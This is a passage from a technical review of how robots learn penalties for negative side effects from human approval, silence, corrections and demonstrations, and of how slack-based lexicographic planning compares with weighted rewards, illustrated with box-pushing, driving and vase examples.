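With binary approval, an owner who judges by comparison has a moving threshold and disapproves when the damage is worse than usual. If the robot usually breaks two vases, approval when it breaks one shows only that one broken vase is no worse than two. Such approval can still be useful if the usual damage varies. An owner who praises a robot for scraping the wall when it used to stain the rug has ranked the scrape as less severe than the stain. To use this evidence, the robot needs to know what damage the owner regards as usual. A visitor who never saw it break two vases would react differently to the same broken vase.

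### Later evidence that standards shift

The 2017 experiment is still influential. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites it for the claim that people tend to reward improvement, and concludes that such feedback is better represented as an advantage than as a reward.

More recently, *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reanalysed feedback from 50 people who had each watched agents learn three simulated games, including bowling and a treasure hunt, and rated them continuously between −1 and 1 for 5 to 10 minutes per game. Ji and Chen plotted short stretches of play, with similar ones close together, and found that neighbouring points often had very different ratings, though less clearly in the bowling game. They attribute this to rising expectations, since people may reward an agent for exploring at first and later want it to head for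 the goal. The plots fit that explanation, but they don't show when each person gave each rating, so lapses of attention could also explain the differences.

To correct for this, Ji and Chen compare only ratings that the same person gave within about 5 seconds, assuming that the person's standards hardly change in that time. The vase table shows why this should help. The signals in its first three rows differ, but in each row breaking one vase scores 5 more than breaking two. However, Ji and Chen record only which stretch of play had the higher rating, and they count small differences as ties. A robot trained this way could learn that breaking two vases is worse than breaking one, but its training labels would not include the difference of 5.

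Judging by comparison also requires people to notice whether an agent has improved. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) describes a user study of this question and notes that researchers have studied it less than how agents learn from people. An owner who misses an improvement will compare the robot with an outdated version of it.

### When the trainer says nothing

Many people don't respond to every action, and some rarely express disapproval at all. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, asked volunteers to train a virtual dog to chase away rats that approached from different sides. The volunteers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. In 125 of 227 training sessions they usually rewarded correct moves but stayed silent after most mistakes. In 93 they usually responded to both, and in only 6 did they mainly punish mistakes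 and let correct moves pass. (In the other 3 they rarely responded at all.)

These proportions depend on who the trainers are. Loftin and colleagues recruited some of the volunteers from dog-training forums, where trainers commonly reward good behaviour and ignore bad. Paid Mechanical Turk workers who trained the same dog responded to both correct and incorrect moves in 85% of sessions.

The meaning of silence therefore depends on the trainer's habits. In the model that Loftin and colleagues propose, the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ₊ if the action seemed correct and μ₋ if it seemed wrong. This gives

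P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋.

The volunteers' estimated error rate was 0.085. For a trainer who mostly rewards, with μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9, silence has a probability of 0.17 after a correct action and 0.83 after a wrong one. Silence is therefore about 5 to 1 evidence of a mistake, compared with about 11 to 1 for an explicit punishment. For a trainer who mostly punishes, with these values swapped, silence is about 5 to 1 evidence that the action was correct. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence is not evidence either way.

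An algorithm can estimate these habits from actions already known to be correct or incorrect. In a second study, 26 volunteers trained at least one agent to the end, and an algorithm that did this learned the whole task in significantly fewer steps than one that ignored silence.

None of this measures severity, because the model has only correct and wrong actions, and every mistake in the task had the same result, the rat getting in. Loftin and colleagues also doubt that stronger or repeated feedback reliably shows how much better one action is than another, since it may reflect the trainer's frustration or certainty. Graded approval may have the same problem.

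Silence could be evidence of severity if people respond more often as damage gets worse, which would fit Metz and colleagues' suggestion that a volunteered thumbs-down marks a strong reaction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an owner stays silent after 10% of harmless runs (because they usually praise those), 80% of runs that scratch the wall, and 10% of runs that flood the kitchen. Silence would then suggest mild damage, and the owner's two buttons would in effect give three grades. But an owner who judges by comparison may also stay silent about serious damage that has become routine.

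A TAMER agent avoids such inferences by making no update when it receives no signal. Knox and Stone chose this rule because the trainer may not be paying attention or may have stopped training. An owner who is out when the kitchen floods also gives no feedback, so a robot would have to know that someone was watching before it could take silence as a sign of mild damage.

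## Strict and lenient approval in box pushing and driving

A simulated user has a fixed threshold for disapproval and answers every question, whereas real trainers change their standards and often say nothing about mistakes. Simulation therefore lets researchers study the effect of the threshold on its own. Saisubramanian and colleagues ran such experiments in 2020 and extended them in 2022, comparing a strict user, who disapproves of every side effect, with a lenient user, who disapproves only of severe ones. Neither user's answers distinguish all three levels of damage in the experiments, but the robot makes different mistakes with each user.

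### Two tasks on a grid

Both tasks take place on a 15 by 15 grid. In the first, a robot pushes a box to a goal across a floor with three types of surface. Pushing the box over one type causes mild damage, with a penalty of 5 per action, and pushing it over another causes severe damage, with a penalty of 10. The third type is harmless.

In the second task, a car has to reach a goal at the lowest cost. Each move costs 2 at low speed and 1 at high speed. Driving fast through a puddle splashes water, for a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. The car can always prevent a splash by slowing down, which adds 1 to the cost. The short paper *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) also uses this task and its penalties.

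The researchers made five versions of each task. In box pushing they varied where the box started and where the damaging surfaces were, and in driving they varied the start, the goal, the puddles and the pedestrians. They then averaged the true penalty over 100 trials. For comparison, they included an agent that was given all the penalties from the start and another that learned nothing about damage and optimised only its task.

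The researchers chose the penalties of 5 and 10 themselves, so the experiments can test how well an agent recovers a known 2-to-1 ratio. They provide no evidence that people consider a soaked pedestrian twice as bad as a splash on an empty pavement.

### From verdicts to penalties

The agent picks a random state and action, such as pushing the box left from a particular cell, and asks about that pair. It never asks about the same pair twice. In the ideal version of the experiment, the answer is the exact penalty. In the approval version, an approved action gets a penalty of zero and a disapproved one gets the fixed penalty k, which Saisubramanian and colleagues set to 10, the largest penalty in the problem.

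In the threshold model, the strict user's τ is below the mild penalty, and the lenient user's τ is between the mild and severe penalties.

| Damage | Exact penalty | Strict approval | Lenient approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Severe | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Both kinds of approval give the right penalty for harmless and severe actions. For mild damage, the penalty is 5 too high under strict approval and 5 too low under lenient approval. Setting k to 5 would correct the mild penalty under strict approval but halve the severe one.

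The agent next uses a random forest to predict penalties for actions it hasn't asked about. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts examples by simple questions about their features. In the box task the forest receives only two features, the type of surface and whether the robot is pushing the box. That gives six combinations, so an answer about one cell also applies to every other cell with the same surface.

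This makes learning fairly quick, unless the damaging surface is rare. Suppose only 1% of the possible questions concern pushing the box over the severe surface. After 100 random questions, there is still about a 37% chance that the agent has not asked about it. After 500, the chance is below 1%.

Finally, the agent plans again with the learned penalties. Among the plans whose loss of task reward stays within the slack, it chooses the one with the lowest total penalty. If several plans tie, it chooses the one with the highest task reward.

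With this planning rule, the size of k doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. Doubling k doubles every route's total penalty without changing their order, so the agent would take the same route with k = 1 as with k = 1,000. k did matter in the first example, with the rug and the scraped wall, because the robot added the penalty to the number of pushes. Here the slack limits how far the robot will go to avoid damage. The experiments therefore test whether approval ranks routes correctly by damage, and they don't test whether 10 is a good value for k.

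An agent can also treat disapproval as a ban. Saisubramanian and colleagues used such an agent for comparison in a separate part of the 2022 paper, about changing the environment to prevent damage. It disabled every disapproved action and planned again, but if the new plan exceeded the slack, it ignored the feedback and returned to its original plan. This agent failed to reduce the damage in box pushing, partly because the slack was zero. A finite penalty is more flexible because the robot can still choose the least damaging of several bad routes.

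### Three routes for the same box

Both kinds of approval can mislead the robot. Suppose it has three routes to choose from, all within the slack, and has learned its penalties perfectly from the answers it received.

| Route | Moves | Damaging cells | True penalty | Strict approval | Lenient approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | Three mild | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 20 | Two severe | 20 | 20 | 20 |
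| C | 23 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If something blocks route C, some damage is unavoidable and route A is the best choice. A robot that learned from strict approval takes route B, because it treats all damaging cells as equally bad and B has fewer of them. A robot that learned from lenient approval takes route A.

When route C is open, the result is reversed. With strict approval, C is the only route without a penalty, so the robot takes it. With lenient approval, A and C both have a penalty of zero, so the robot takes the shorter route A and causes damage worth 15 that it could have avoided.

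Strict approval makes the robot minimise the number of damaging cells, whatever their severity. If one route has m mild cells and another has s severe ones, the robot wrongly chooses the severe route when s < m < 2s. This never happens with one severe cell, and with two it happens only when the other route has three mild cells.

The mistake also has a limit. A route with n damaging cells has a true penalty between 5n and 10n. The robot chooses a route with the smallest n, so that route's true penalty is at most twice the lowest available. More generally, the limit is the ratio of the worst damage to the mildest. Strict approval is therefore a reasonable guide when side effects are similarly severe, but a poor one when some are a hundred times as bad as others.

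Lenient approval makes the robot minimise the number of severe cells and ignore mild ones. This works for routes A and B, but it can also go wrong when damage is unavoidable. Suppose one route crosses a single severe cell, for a true penalty of 10, and another crosses five mild cells, for a true penalty of 25. Lenient approval leads the robot to take the second route, while strict approval would lead it to take the first, which is better. Under lenient approval, only the length of the route limits how much mild damage the robot will cause to avoid one severe cell. So when damage is unavoidable, which kind of approval works better depends on the layout of the floor.

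### Results when the agent can avoid all damage

In versions of the tasks with avoidable side effects, Saisubramanian and colleagues found that 500 questions were enough to substantially reduce damage when the agent learned from strict approval or received exact penalties. Lenient approval reduced damage less, which they attribute to the missing information about mild damage. Asking more questions wouldn't solve this, because a lenient user always approves of mild damage.

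The good result for strict approval depends on how the researchers set the slack. They chose the smallest amount that would let the agent finish without causing damage. A clean route like C was therefore always available, and the agent only had to learn which actions were harmful. Knowing the size of each penalty could not have led it to a less damaging route. If a user allowed less slack, the clean route might be too long, and the agent would again have to choose between mild and severe damage.

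According to the 2022 paper's overview of earlier methods, the new approach distinguishes side effects of different magnitudes. This is true when the agent receives exact penalties, but neither strict nor lenient approval separates all three levels of severity.

The features available to the agent also matter. In another experiment, Saisubramanian and colleagues withheld the surface type from the forest, so its only input was whether the robot was pushing the box. The agent became worse at avoiding damage with the various kinds of feedback, because pushes over a rug and pushes over bare floor now looked identical but received different verdicts. If a strict user disapproved of a fifth of all pushes, for example, the average label for every push would be 2. That number would reflect how common the damage was rather than how severe, and the robot would have no reason to prefer one surface to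 another.

The researchers also tested two other kinds of human feedback that use the same fixed penalty k. With corrections, the user watches the agent and replaces any unacceptable action with an acceptable one. The agent then assigns k to every other action in that state, including harmless ones. Corrections needed fewer samples than the other methods because each one shows the agent an acceptable action, but someone has to supervise the agent constantly.

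With demonstrations, the user completes the task a limited number of times, and the agent assigns k to its own planned action wherever that differs from the user's. This worked better than no feedback but didn't always minimise the damage, even with more demonstrations. Saisubramanian and colleagues give several reasons, including that the agent learns nothing about states the user never visited and that it can't tell mild damage from severe. The lack of data on unvisited states seems the better explanation, since an agent learning from strict approval can't tell mild damage from severe either, yet it did well in the same tasks.

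Finally, the agent explored a simulator that returned the exact penalty for each harmful action. It tried a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time and otherwise followed its original plan. All three rates worked about equally well within 100 episodes. The agent mostly learned about the area around its original route, but this was often the part of the grid that mattered. Someone still has to put the right penalties into the simulator, so exploration does not remove the need to measure severity.

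### Results when some damage is unavoidable

Saisubramanian and colleagues made damage unavoidable by arranging the floor so that every path to the goal crossed some harmful surface. No amount of slack would have allowed a clean route, so they set the slack to 15% of the task's expected cost. Strict approval performed worse under these conditions. They attribute this to the agent's inability to distinguish between severities, as in the choice between routes A and B.

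Lenient approval performed much as it had when damage was avoidable. This matches the example but doesn't justify lenience in general, because a floor with many mild cells and few severe ones could produce the opposite result.

Corrections also continued to work well, even though they use the same k for every unacceptable action. When every action in a state causes damage, the simulated user names the least damaging one, so a correction gives information about relative severity that a simple disapproval lacks. Demonstrations caught up with the other methods too, perhaps because the demonstrated routes were likewise among the less damaging ones.

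The evidence against strict approval comes mainly from box pushing. Saisubramanian and colleagues wrote in the 2020 paper that they had obtained similar results for driving, but in the 2022 version they report no driving results for unavoidable damage, explaining that the car can always slow down at a puddle. Both statements may be true if the 2020 experiment limited how much the car could slow down. For example, a car that crosses 20 cells at high speed has a cost of 20, and a slack of 15% allows it to slow down only three times. If its only route had five puddles, it would have to splash through two. The 2020 paper doesn't describe the driving experiment in enough detail to check this.

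### Approval with more than two levels

Saisubramanian and colleagues say they used two types of approval for simplicity. More complex forms would let the agent learn several levels of severity, using what they call a piecewise penalty function, which rises in steps, with one value for each level of approval.

Asking a strict user and a lenient user the same question would already distinguish three levels of severity. If both approve, the action is harmless. If only the strict user disapproves, the damage is mild, and if both disapprove, it is severe. Averaging their labels gives penalties of 0, 5 and 10, which are exactly right.

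This is partly a coincidence. The average for mild damage would still be 5 if its true penalty were 2 or 8, because the two answers show only that the penalty lies between the two thresholds. Someone has to choose the height of each step, but a middle value of 5 is enough to rank all three routes correctly.

### What simulated approval leaves out

The papers call the source of the feedback an oracle, meaning that it always answers correctly, and they describe no human participants in these experiments. The oracle's verdicts follow from the known penalties and the chosen threshold. In the 2022 paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that real people respond slowly and make mistakes, and they leave robustness to such errors for future work. Saisubramanian's (2021) talk slides, *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, also list delayed and noisy feedback as research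 directions.

The experiments use more questions than a person in a real home would likely answer. At 10 seconds each, 500 questions would take about 83 minutes, and 7,000, the largest budget in the experiments, would take more than 19 hours. Saisubramanian and colleagues concede that people often can't give feedback on randomly chosen actions.

Occasional random mistakes may be less of a problem, because the forest averages many answers about the same type of surface. If a strict user gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the average label becomes 1 for a harmless cell and 9 for a damaging one. Routes A, B and C then have total penalties of 44, 36 and 23, so the robot still takes C, the clean route. The error rate would have to reach about 29% before the false penalties on C's three extra moves outweighed the damage on B and made B look better.

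A somewhat inconsistent simulated user could even be easier to learn from than a perfectly consistent one. If route C is blocked and the user always disapproves of severe damage but disapproves of mild damage only 60% of the time, the labels average 10 for severe damage and 6 for mild damage. Ignoring the small labels on harmless cells, the penalty is 18 for route A (three mild cells at 6 each) and 20 for route B (two severe cells at 10 each), so the robot now correctly prefers A. The same holds whenever the user disapproves of mild damage less than two thirds of the time. In the threshold model with noise, different disapproval rates likewise reveal differences in severity.

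Systematic differences between real and simulated users are harder to average out. A simulated strict user disapproves of a push over the rug whether or not the robot has an alternative. A real owner who knows that the rug covers the only way through might approve of the same push, and so be lenient where strict approval works badly. Someone used to dirty rugs might also approve of the push when a clean route exists, and the robot would then dirty the rug needlessly.

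### Tests since 2022

In the closest later test, from the same line of research, Anand and Saisubramanian simulated approval in several new tasks and gave every disapproved action a penalty of 10, which corresponds to strict approval with k set to the maximum. They did not include a lenient user, and they added the penalty to the task reward with equal weights instead of using slack. The size of k does matter in such a sum, since a robot that assigns 10 to mild damage will take a detour of up to 10 moves to avoid damage that warrants a penalty of only 5.

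Their results don't clearly confirm the weakness of strict approval. Plain approval performed about as well as approval with severity labels, even though two of the tasks had unavoidable side effects. Both needed many samples, so the agents may not have learned enough for the labels to make a difference. The layouts may also have contained few choices like the one between routes A and B. The study is not a direct replication, because the tasks, the planning method and the way of choosing questions all changed.

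The 2026 version of Anand and Saisubramanian's paper adds feedback from real people. Twelve participants took part in a pilot study with a simulated grid, and 30 gave feedback to a physical robot arm that had to move an object without hitting others. These studies tested a method for choosing when to ask for feedback and in what form. They did not compare strict and lenient users, so how a real person's threshold affects the learned penalty remains largely untested in these tasks.

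## Weights and slack: setting the penalty against task reward

Even with a perfect penalty function, a robot needs a rule for how much delay to accept to avoid a given amount of damage. It can add the penalty to the task's cost, as Anand and Saisubramanian did, or minimise damage within a limit on delay, as in the box-pushing and driving experiments. The two methods can produce different routes from the same penalties, and they require different information from the owner.

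Suppose a robot can push its box to the goal by a direct route that takes 20 moves and does severe damage in two cells, or by a detour that takes 26 moves and does no damage.

### A weight as a price

With a weighted sum, the robot minimises the number of moves plus w times the total penalty. If each severe cell has a penalty of 10, the direct route scores 20 + 20w. The detour scores 26 whatever the weight, so the robot takes it when w exceeds 0.3.

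If the robot instead learned from binary approval and the designer coded the answers as 0 and 1, the direct route scores 20 + 2w, and the robot takes the detour only when w exceeds 3. The floor and the owner's opinion of it are the same as before. In both cases, the robot takes the detour when the weight times the penalty for one cell is more than 3 moves, which is the six extra moves divided between two cells.

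The weight w and the label given to a disapproved side effect influence the robot's choice only through their product. A disapproval doesn't determine that product, so someone has to choose it by hand, and leaving w at 1 just means choosing it through the label. With w = 1, a label of 10 makes the robot accept a detour of 10 moves to avoid damaging one cell, while a label of 1 sends it straight over the damage.

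### Slack as a budget

The alternative is lexicographic planning, which ranks policies by the first objective and uses the second only to break ties, just as a dictionary compares second letters only when the first letters match. If the task strictly came first, the robot would ruin any number of rugs to save one move.

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, made this ordering less rigid by adding slack. They tested the method on a simulated car that can drive itself only on main roads. When the driver is alert, the car minimises travel time, but it may add up to 10 seconds to the expected journey time so that it can drive itself for more of the route.

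For a robot that causes side effects, let C(π) be the expected task cost of policy π, C* the lowest possible task cost and D(π) the expected total penalty. With a slack of δ, the robot solves

minimise D(π) subject to C(π) − C* ≤ δ.

In the example C* is 20. If δ is less than 6, the robot has to take the direct route. If δ is 6 or more, both routes are within the limit and it takes the detour.

As in the box-pushing experiments, multiplying every penalty by the same positive number makes no difference, because it doesn't change the order of the D(π) values, and the limit on task cost doesn't depend on the penalties.

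The ratios between penalties still matter, and harmless actions need a penalty of exactly zero. If an error added 4 to the penalty of every move, the penalties would total 100 on the direct route and 104 on the detour, so the robot would take the direct route and cause the damage.

Slack therefore removes the need to choose the size of k, but whoever sets δ still has to decide how much delay a clean floor is worth. Since δ is in the same unit as the task, such as moves or minutes, an owner may find it easier to think about than a weight.

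### Computing the slack

Saisubramanian and colleagues give an algorithm for finding the smallest slack that prevents all damage:

1. Solve the task without considering damage. The lowest expected cost from the start is 20.
2. Disable every action that has a side effect, which here means pushing the box over either severe cell.
3. Solve the task again. The lowest cost is now 26. If the robot can no longer reach the goal, the damage is unavoidable and the algorithm returns an infinite slack.
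4. Take the absolute difference between the two costs, which is 6.

The proof is by contradiction, but the argument can be stated directly. A slack of 6 is enough because the route from the third step does no damage and costs 6 more than the fastest one. A smaller slack is not enough because any policy that does no damage uses only the actions that are still enabled, and the lowest cost with those actions, computed in the third step, is 26. The result depends on solving both problems exactly and on having a correct list of harmful actions.

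The algorithm doesn't use the severity of each action, so a strict user's answers are enough. With a lenient user's answers, it would find only the slack needed to prevent severe damage. But because it ignores severity, it returns a slack of 6 whether the box would leave two faint smudges or ruin the floor. Keeping the floor clean takes six extra moves on this map, and the owner may accept many more or far fewer. Saisubramanian and colleagues let the user set the slack if damage is unavoidable or if the computed value exceeds the user's tolerance.

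### Dividing the slack between actions

Wray and colleagues' planner applies the slack separately in each state. It first works out the best expected task value from that state, then keeps only the actions that come within η of it. The next objective can choose only among those. They set

η = (1 − γ) · δ,

where γ is the discount factor. This guards against the worst case, in which the robot loses the full η at every step. The discounted total loss is then η + γη + γ²η + …, which adds up to η/(1 − γ), or exactly δ.

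This rule doesn't work for a robot that makes one large detour. Saisubramanian and colleagues used a γ of 0.95, for which a slack of 6 gives an η of 0.3. If the robot commits to the detour at a single fork, that one action loses 6, which is 20 times its allowance. The planner removes the action, and the robot crosses the severe cells even though the whole detour is within the slack. Spreading the detour over three sideways steps doesn't help, because each step adds two moves and still exceeds the allowance. The planner would keep the single action only if the slack were at least 120, six times the cost of the entire task.

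These figures don't discount the moves themselves, but doing so gives the same result. The direct route then totals about 12.8 and the detour about 14.7, so the computed slack is 1.9 and the allowance per action is less than 0.1.

Wray and colleagues describe their bound as a worst-case guarantee that can be relaxed in practice. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the same formula, but their robots avoided damage, so the researchers presumably used a looser version.

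In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, Miura, Wray and Zilberstein warn that the per-action rule excludes too many actions and can produce policies arbitrarily worse than the best one. They instead apply the slack once, to the total expected cost from the start, so a detour that costs exactly 6 more is acceptable. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also defines slack for whole policies.

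When the limit applies to expected cost, a robot can sometimes lower its expected penalty by choosing at random. Suppose the owner allows a slack of only 3. A robot that always takes the same route has to take the direct one, which has a penalty of 20. If it takes the detour with probability one half, its expected cost is 23 and its expected penalty is 10. In Miura and colleagues' simulated search-and-rescue task, randomised policies gave a fairly smooth trade-off between time and fuel, whereas under the per-action rule the results jumped as the allowance grew. On one of their simulated racetracks, however, the two methods did about equally well on the secondary objectives. An owner may also dislike a robot that stays within its limit on average but decides at random on each run whether to damage the floor.

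### Experiments with slack and a fixed weight

Saisubramanian and colleagues varied the slack from 40% to 100% of its computed value in tasks with avoidable damage. The agents had learned their penalties from 7,000 questions or 100 episodes of exploration. More slack tended to reduce the average penalty, while performance on the task changed only slightly. The researchers conclude that the computed values are reasonable.

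In the example with two routes, 40% of the slack is 2.4 moves, which doesn't change the robot's route. A smaller slack can still help if a map has several damaging areas that the robot can avoid separately. But if the slack is only enough to go around some of them, a strict user's labels may again lead the robot to avoid mild damage and cause severe damage.

The researchers set the slack for unavoidable damage at 15% because the computed slack for avoidable damage was typically no more than that. The figure reflects the layouts they designed, not how long anyone was willing to wait. In the example, 15% is 3 moves, half of what the detour needs.

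Saisubramanian and colleagues also compared their method with a weighted sum. They adapted a 2019 method by Krakovna and colleagues that subtracts β times a measure of change in the environment from the task reward. In place of the measure of change, they used penalties learned from exact answers to random questions. They tried values of β from 0.1 to 0.9, since their formulation gives priority to the task, and reported results for 0.8, which had given the best trade-off in training.

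The weighted agent did poorly with learned penalties, no matter how many questions it had asked. It did much better with the true penalties, sometimes about as well as the agent that knew all the penalties from the start. Weighting can therefore work in these tasks, though it seems to be more sensitive to errors in the learned penalties.

The comparison also favours slack because Saisubramanian and colleagues judged the agents by the damage they caused, and had set the slack just high enough to prevent all of it. At a weight of 0.8, a mild cell's penalty of 5 counts only as much as 4 moves. A weighted agent that crosses the cell instead of making a 5-move detour is following its weight correctly, but it scores worse on damage. The tested weights also suit penalties of 5 and 10. If the labels had been 0 and 1, none of those weights would have been high enough to make the agent take the detour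 in the two-route example.

### A small gain for a long detour

The robot uses whatever slack it has if that reduces the damage at all. Suppose it has a third route that takes 21 moves and crosses one mild cell.

| Route | Moves | Penalty | Total at weight 0.8 | Slack at which the robot chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 20 | 20 | 36 | Less than 1 |
| Short detour | 21 | 5 | 25 | From 1 to just under 6 |
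| Long detour | 26 | 0 | 26 | 6 or more |

Most of the improvement comes from the first extra move, which reduces the penalty from 20 to 5. With a slack of 6, the robot makes five more moves to avoid a single mild cell. At a weight of 0.8, it takes the short detour instead.

Saisubramanian and colleagues give an example in which an agent needs a slack of half its task cost to avoid all damage, but a slack of a quarter would leave an expected penalty of only 3. They concede that in many problems the user may not want to accept so much extra slack for such a small improvement. Their algorithm finds the smallest slack that prevents all damage, without checking whether the last part of that slack is worth using.

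### The case against weights

Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons for preferring slack to weights. The task has priority in the settings they study, and the task reward and the penalty may have different units. Weights also need careful tuning, and they don't guarantee how well the agent will do its task.

The lack of a guarantee is the most serious of these objections for penalties learned from approval, because their scale is arbitrary. If a designer gives disapproved actions a penalty of 100 and leaves the weight at 1, the robot will accept up to 200 extra moves to avoid two cells. With a slack of 6, no error in the penalties can delay it by more than 6 moves on average, if its model of the task is correct. The difference in units is a weaker objection, since a weight exists to convert one unit into another, though the right rate is difficult to find.

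Wray and colleagues add that weights can't reproduce every lexicographic policy. In their example, which has four states and two objectives, the weight on the first objective has to be exactly 1/3 to get the right actions in the first two states, with ties broken the right way. It has to be exactly 2/3 in the other two, so no single weight works. The example depends on the order of priority changing from state to state, as when a driver becomes tired and starts to care more about effort than time, so it doesn't apply directly to a robot that always puts its task first.

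Such a robot does have a related limitation, in that no weight makes it choose certain routes. Suppose we add a third route to the original two, with 24 moves and a penalty of 10. It beats the direct route only if w is above 0.4, and it beats the 26-move detour only if w is below 0.2, so no weight selects it. With a slack of 4, a robot that always takes the same route would choose it. Missing this route may not matter much, however, because a robot that took the detour on two thirds of its runs and the direct route on the rest would also average 24 moves, with an average penalty of only 6.7.

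### The case for weights

A weight trades penalty against extra moves at the same rate in every job, whereas a slack allows up to the same number of extra moves in every job. Suppose the robot needs 6 extra moves to avoid one mild cell in the hall, with a penalty of 5, and 7 to avoid ten severe cells in the living room, with a total penalty of 100. With a slack of 6 for each job, it makes the detour in the hall but crosses the severe cells in the living room. With a weight of 1, it crosses the mild cell in the hall and makes the detour in the living room. The robot makes one more move in total with the weight than with the slack, but causes far less damage.

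A fixed slack can also make the robot's choice depend on routes it doesn't take. In the original two-route example, suppose someone opens a door, creating a 15-move shortcut across three severe cells. Slack counts from the fastest route, so a slack of 6 now allows 21 moves, and the 26-move detour is too long. The direct route does less damage than the shortcut, so the robot takes it and damages two cells that it used to avoid. A robot with a weight of 1 would stay on the detour. The slack would have to increase to 11 to allow the detour again.

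Expected utility theory provides a more general argument for combining delay and damage on one scale. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, review von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, which starts from four axioms about how a person ranks gambles. The person can compare any two gambles (completeness) and ranks them without cycles (transitivity). Mixing each of two gambles with a third in the same proportion doesn't change their order (independence). If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mix of A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity). A person whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks gambles by the expected value of a single number.

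Continuity is the axiom that matters here. An owner who would accept a one-in-a-billion chance of a ruined rug to get a quick delivery, rather than a slow one that keeps the rug clean, is weighing damage against delay, as continuity requires. Shakerinava and colleagues extend the theory to sequences of events by assuming that past events don't affect preferences about future ones, which gives each event its own reward. With continuity, that reward is a single number, so the reward for a push over the rug combines the time it takes with the damage it does, and a weight and a penalty can express this combination.

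Without continuity, the reward may have to be a list of numbers that the agent compares lexicographically. Shakerinava and colleagues' main example is an outcome so bad that no benefit justifies any chance of it. That example supports putting safety first, but Saisubramanian and colleagues put the task first and consider only damage that is undesirable without being catastrophic. Few owners would want a robot that would ruin any number of rugs to save one move. Slack prevents this, but it can make the robot's choices inconsistent, as when the door opens.

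Miura and colleagues recommend weights when the designer knows the exact trade-off, since ordinary single-objective planners can then solve the problem. They recommend slack when it's easier to say how much worse than the best result is acceptable. Whether either number can be inferred from people's approval depends on what those people are asked to compare.

### Learning the trade-off from people

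An owner's comparisons of whole routes reveal the product of weight and penalty. If an owner would take a 26-move route to avoid damaging two severe cells, but not a 32-move route, then avoiding damage to each cell is worth between 3 and 6 extra moves to them, assuming the cells are equally bad and damage adds up. The same answers put the acceptable slack between 6 and 12 moves, but only for that amount of damage.

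*CRED* (2026) describes a user study with this kind of comparison, in which participants chose between six pairs of robot trajectories per task. In a navigation task, the learned reward combined path length with the distance travelled on each type of surface. The weights were −1 per unit of path length and −2 per unit of distance on grass, so crossing grass added a penalty twice as large as the one for the distance itself. However, the researchers seem to have specified these weights themselves, since they suggest that some outliers in a separate tabletop task came from participants who didn't follow instructions. The study is therefore better evidence that an algorithm can recover a known trade-off from a few choices than it is of which trade-off people want.

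Risk makes choices harder to interpret. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* that people give too much weight to rare bad events, while most learning methods assume that they weigh outcomes by their actual probabilities. Suppose someone would accept at most a 1% chance of a collision to save a minute, but treats that 1% as if it were 5%. A method that makes the usual assumption would infer a penalty of 100 minutes for the collision, when the person's own valuation is 20. In their preliminary experiments on robots moving among people, a model of risk-sensitive choice recovered much better rewards when the users were risk-sensitive.

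Preferences may also reflect both the task and the damage, in unknown proportions. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) criticises earlier methods for requiring the two to be separated in advance, for instance with different types of preference labels. It instead treats each preference as a mixture of several unknown objectives. This is more realistic for approval too, because an owner may approve of a run for its speed or for the clean floor.

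Other recent methods learn part of the trade-off and leave the rest to a person. In *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025) infer from expert trajectories which context applies in each state, and the context determines the order of the objectives. This establishes where avoiding damage should take priority over speed, but not how many minutes the robot should give up to avoid damage elsewhere. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns the separate rewards from a teacher's preferences and trains a policy that takes the weights as an input, so someone still has to supply them.

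Similarly, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns a cost function from preferences but uses a limit on total cost that designers set for each task. The agent maximises task reward within a limit on damage, which is the reverse of slack planning. When the researchers used the same limit of 20 for six simulated tasks, task reward fell to near zero in two of them for every method, including the oracle used for comparison. The limit left plenty of room for the task in the other four, so it had to be set separately for each task even with a well-learned cost function.

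## Approval with a severity label attached

Weights and slack both work better when the penalties are in the right proportion, which yes-or-no approval can't guarantee. Annotated approval tries to fix this by having the person mark the damage as mild or severe. In Anand and Saisubramanian's simulations, it performed only about as well as plain approval. The detailed scores suggest that this was because the robot learned very little from either, rather than because severity labels add little.

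Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) presented *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects* at a workshop. They wrote a longer version in December 2024, and Anand and four co-authors published a journal version in February 2026.

### What each answer teaches about a vase

In one simulated task, a robot crosses a room to reach a goal and may break vases on the way. The true penalty is 5 for breaking a vase on carpet (mild) and 10 for breaking one on a hard floor (severe). The program labels each answer none, mild or severe, and converts these labels into penalties of 0, 5 and 10. With plain approval, it can't assign the mild label, so it treats every disapproved action as severe.

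| | No vase broken | Vase on carpet | Vase on hard floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| True penalty | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Learned from plain approval | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Learned from annotated approval | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Other kinds of feedback distort the penalties differently. Corrections again penalise every other action in the state, here by labelling them severe. When a person picks the safer of two actions, the robot labels the chosen one harmless (a penalty of 0) and the other severe (10). The simulated person chooses at random if both actions would break a vase, so even breaking a vase on a hard floor can get a penalty of 0. When both actions are harmless, the one not chosen still gets a penalty of 10.

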